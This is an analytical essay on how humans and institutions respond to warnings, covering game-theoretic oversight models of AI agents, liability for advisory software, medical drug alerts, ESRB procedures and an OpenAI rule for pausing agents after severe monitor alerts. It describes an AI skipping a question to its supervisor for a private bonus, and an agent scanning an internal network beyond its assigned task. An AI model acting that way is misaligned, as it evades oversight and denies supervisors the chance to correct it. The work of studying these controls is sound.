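*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an AI agent that can warn its human supervisor about its next step. At each step, the AI chooses to "play" (act alone) or "ask", and at the same time the supervisor chooses to "trust" or "oversee". She can change the action or shut the AI down only if it asks and she oversees.

Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, the human can't lose when the AI gains by asking less often. Each side's payoff must consist of a score that both share and a remainder that its own choices can't affect. If the AI gains by acting alone, the shared score must have risen. The human then gains too, provided that asking is a burden on her, meaning that the remainder of her payoff doesn't fall when the AI asks less. The designer has to build these conditions into the system. A private bonus for finishing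 quickly could break them, because the AI might then gain by skipping a question the human would have wanted it to ask.

In a simulated grid with patches of lava, the AI learned to ask near the lava and the human player learned to oversee there. The AI then finished its task without entering the lava, even though the human player could only pick at random among moves that avoided it. Overman and Bayati also found that the system reduced safety violations on tasks with software tools, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. But language models played both roles in that test, so it doesn't show whether a busy person would learn when to check.

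Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, adds private information on both sides. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show whether the shelf is sound, but its supervisor can't see them. The grab is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, and she puts the chance of a faulty shelf at 30%. On average the grab is worth

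0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = 49,

so she lets it go ahead. She would stop it only if she thought the chance of a fault was above 430/1,270, or about 34%.

Now suppose the robot detects a fault. If it asks and the supervisor treats the question as routine, her estimate stays at 30% and she won't intervene. Asking also takes time, which counts as a loss of 100. The robot therefore doesn't ask, and the stack will probably fall. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a fault, she would know to stop the grab when it asked. In Tong's example, the robot is only half sure that its supervisor has these priorities. Even so, the shared understanding is worth an average of 0.30 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per proposal.

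Neither side is biased here, yet the robot's question is as useless as a message in a babbling equilibrium. A firm can agree on what a question means before work begins. If it doesn't, Tong shows that the supervisor may learn the meaning over several rounds, either from how earlier proposals turned out or from the robot's decision to ask despite the cost. Her response then comes at least one round late, which is too late if the first fault kills someone.

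### Who pays for bad advice

Liability can also influence a principal's response without dictating it. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models a company that sells predictions to a user whose decisions may harm other people. The company chooses how accurate to make the software, and the user chooses how carefully to think about the consequences of her decision. If she understands how accurate the software is, making her pay for all the harm works best. She then takes enough care and will pay more for accurate software, which gives the company a reason to improve it.

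The argument can fail if the user overestimates the software's accuracy. Suppose each wrong prediction causes £100,000 of harm, and the company could reduce the error rate from 5% to 3% for £1,200 per use. The improvement would prevent an average of £2,000 of harm per use. But the user thinks errors are only 40% as common as they are, so she expects the rate to fall from 2% to 1.2% and will pay only £800 more. If she bears all the liability, the company won't make the improvement. If they split the liability equally, she will pay £400 more and the company will save £1,000 in compensation, so the company will make the improvement.

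Sharing liability doesn't always help in the model. It can also make the user think more or less carefully, depending on how her effort and the software's accuracy interact. The model treats accuracy as a single number, but the maker of a warning system also chooses how readily it warns. A maker that pays for missed dangers but not for false alarms has a reason to warn too often. The EU extended its product liability directive to software in October 2024, but withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in February 2025.

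### Rules for responding to a warning

Institutions can also regulate the response directly. The table lists five kinds of rule, from the least binding to the most.

| Rule | What must follow a warning | When the activity may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Free advice | Nothing | At any time |
| Duty to read | The principal acknowledges the warning | Once she has acknowledged it |
| Act or explain | She follows the warning or gives reasons | Once she has given reasons |
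| Pause unless shown false | She pauses the activity | If she can show that the warning is false |
| Automatic stop | The system stops the activity | Only after a restart |

Non-binding advice lets the principal use everything she knows and requires only her attention. It fails when she is too busy to look or when some of the harm would fall on others rather than on her. The warner can influence her only if she believes it, so it has a reason to protect its record, and this concern for reputation can distort its warnings.

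A duty to read makes it harder to miss a warning. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* explains that a "soft stop" in medical software usually requires a doctor only to acknowledge an alert before proceeding. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* reports that clinicians responded much more to alerts that interrupted their work than to alerts that didn't. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of prescribing alerts, found support for interruptive alerts in randomized trials. Studies of passive alerts also reported good results, but none was randomized.

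The time this duty takes grows with the number of warnings. If each alert takes ten seconds and a doctor gets 100 a day, she spends about 17 minutes on them. The sender doesn't lose that time, so it has little reason to leave out a marginal alert. A hospital could counter this by limiting how many interruptions each department's alerts can cause.

### Act or explain

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), an EU body that watches for dangers to the financial system as a whole, can address recommendations to the EU, national governments, the European Commission or financial supervisors. These recommendations are not legally binding but fall under an "act or explain" procedure (ESRB, 2026). The ESRB's *Recommendations* page explains that the Board decides case by case whether to publish a recommendation, bearing in mind that publicity can encourage compliance. It then monitors whether the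 recipients have acted or explained why they haven't.

A duty to respond gives recipients a reason to consider each recommendation seriously. The warner also learns why a recipient disagrees, so it can correct a mistaken recommendation or answer a weak objection. The warner, in turn, has to be specific, because nobody can assess compliance with a vague appeal for caution. It also risks a public rebuttal if it publishes a poor recommendation.

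An explanation takes effort and may be embarrassing, so the duty also changes the principal's action threshold. Let *k* be what it costs her to explain why she did not act. She will then act when

*p* > (*C* − *k*) / *L*.

Suppose a port loses £40,000 by closing and £400,000 if a storm hits while it is open. If the harbour master must explain any decision to stay open, and doing so costs her the equivalent of £10,000, the storm probability at which she closes falls from 10% to 7.5%. This is an improvement if she had been leaving out the losses of other people's crews, but if she had already counted everything, it makes her close too often. When a precaution costs less than the explanation, she will take it however small the danger. Asking her to explain decisions to act as well would reduce this distortion but take more of her time.

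The Board's procedure is also slow. In December 2019, it published a recommendation about exchanging information on the branches of institutions based outside the EU. The deadline for recipients to submit their reports slipped from the end of 2023 to June 2025, and the Board's assessment followed in January 2026, more than six years after the recommendation. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB compliance report on the establishment of EU-SCICF* (2025) describes a similar delay. In December 2021, the Board recommended that European and national authorities start preparing a framework for coordinating their responses to major cyber incidents, and it published its assessment of that step in August 2025. This pace may suit building institutions gradually, but an operator facing an attack would have to explain her decision within minutes.

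### Pause unless the flag is false

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI set a rule for its most severe alerts about AI agents. Each alert pages staff at any hour, and they are allowed to end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule shifts the burden of proof from responders who want to stop the work to anyone who wants it to continue.

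Suppose a company gets 20 severe alerts a month, one of them true, and staff can clear 15 of the 19 false ones within 30 minutes. Under the new rule, they pause the other five runs, four of them needlessly. Without the rule, they would pause only when convinced of the danger. Suppose that happens for half of the true alerts and none of the false ones. On average, the rule then adds 4.5 pauses and prevents 0.5 serious incidents a month, so it is worthwhile if an incident costs more than nine times as much as a pause.

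A pause also reduces the urgency that would otherwise force a responder to accept someone else's explanation. But the rule doesn't prevent harm before the pause begins. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag worrying activity, so an agent could have up to an hour before anyone has to stop it.

Whether the new rule would have called for a pause on June 27 depends on what counts as a false positive. The alert that day correctly reported that something was scanning OpenAI's internal network, and responders traced the scan to a test of hacking ability. If "false" means that the scan didn't happen, the rule would have called for a pause. If it means that the scan had an innocent explanation, responders might have cleared the alert as they did before. OpenAI could reduce this ambiguity by requiring responders to show that the agents had stayed within their assigned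 task.

Because the rule gives more weight to warnings that are hard to disprove, a vague flag could stop a run that a precise, checkable one would not. Monitor designers therefore have less reason to make their flags precise. Requiring each flag to state what the agent did and where the evidence is would counter this. Researchers who lose time to pauses also have a reason to argue for a narrow definition of "most severe", since the 30-minute rule applies only to those alerts.

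### Alerts that block the action

Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a drug alert that came close to a command. It appeared when a doctor tried to give a patient both warfarin, a blood thinner, and a common antibiotic that raises the risk of bleeding when taken with it. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls the alert a "nearly hard stop". It blocked the order unless the doctor confirmed, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. According to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, the doctor had to call the pharmacy to do so.

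The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to the new alert or to the hospitals' usual procedure, in which a pharmacist intervened. They counted an outcome as a success if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 57.2% of alerts in the new-alert group and 13.5% in the other group. The review board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the benefit was so obvious that a control group would be unethical. After about six months, the board ended the trial because four patients in the new-alert group had experienced delays in getting a drug they needed, though none came to harm.

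The new alert appeared 194 times and led to 111 successes. At the control group's rate, there would have been about 26, so the alert produced roughly 85 more successes, or 21 for each delayed treatment. Whether the benefit justified the delays depends on how many serious bleeds the changed orders prevented and how dangerous the delays could have been. The researchers measured success by counting orders rather than bleeds, so their success figures can't settle this.

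Strom described this combination as one of the very few drug interactions "that have been shown to matter". Yet about 300 patients a year at the two hospitals still receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason, such as HIV. Since even a well-founded warning has exceptions, a hospital that makes hundreds of weaker alerts equally hard to override should expect many more delays. The designer of a blocking alert has to consider exceptions that a doctor would otherwise handle, and should hear quickly about any delays the alert causes.

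Blocking works better when a delay does little harm, and a patient can usually wait more safely for a repeat test than for an urgent drug. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a system, studied by Procop and colleagues, that made doctors telephone the laboratory to repeat any of more than 1,200 tests. Doctors overrode only 3% of the alerts, and the hospital avoided $183,586 in costs over two years, though this figure excludes the doctors' time on the telephone.

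A fully automatic stop acts fastest and doesn't depend on anyone's attention. It also gives the warner authority over the decision, so a biased warner no longer has to persuade anyone, and an outsider who can trigger the alarm can stop the work. OpenAI is building a limited version that would terminate an evaluation if staff don't answer a page within a short time. The right response to an unanswered page depends on the alert. The earlier flag justified a short pause but not ending the run, so an automatic pause would be the better default in that case, provided that someone then comes to look.
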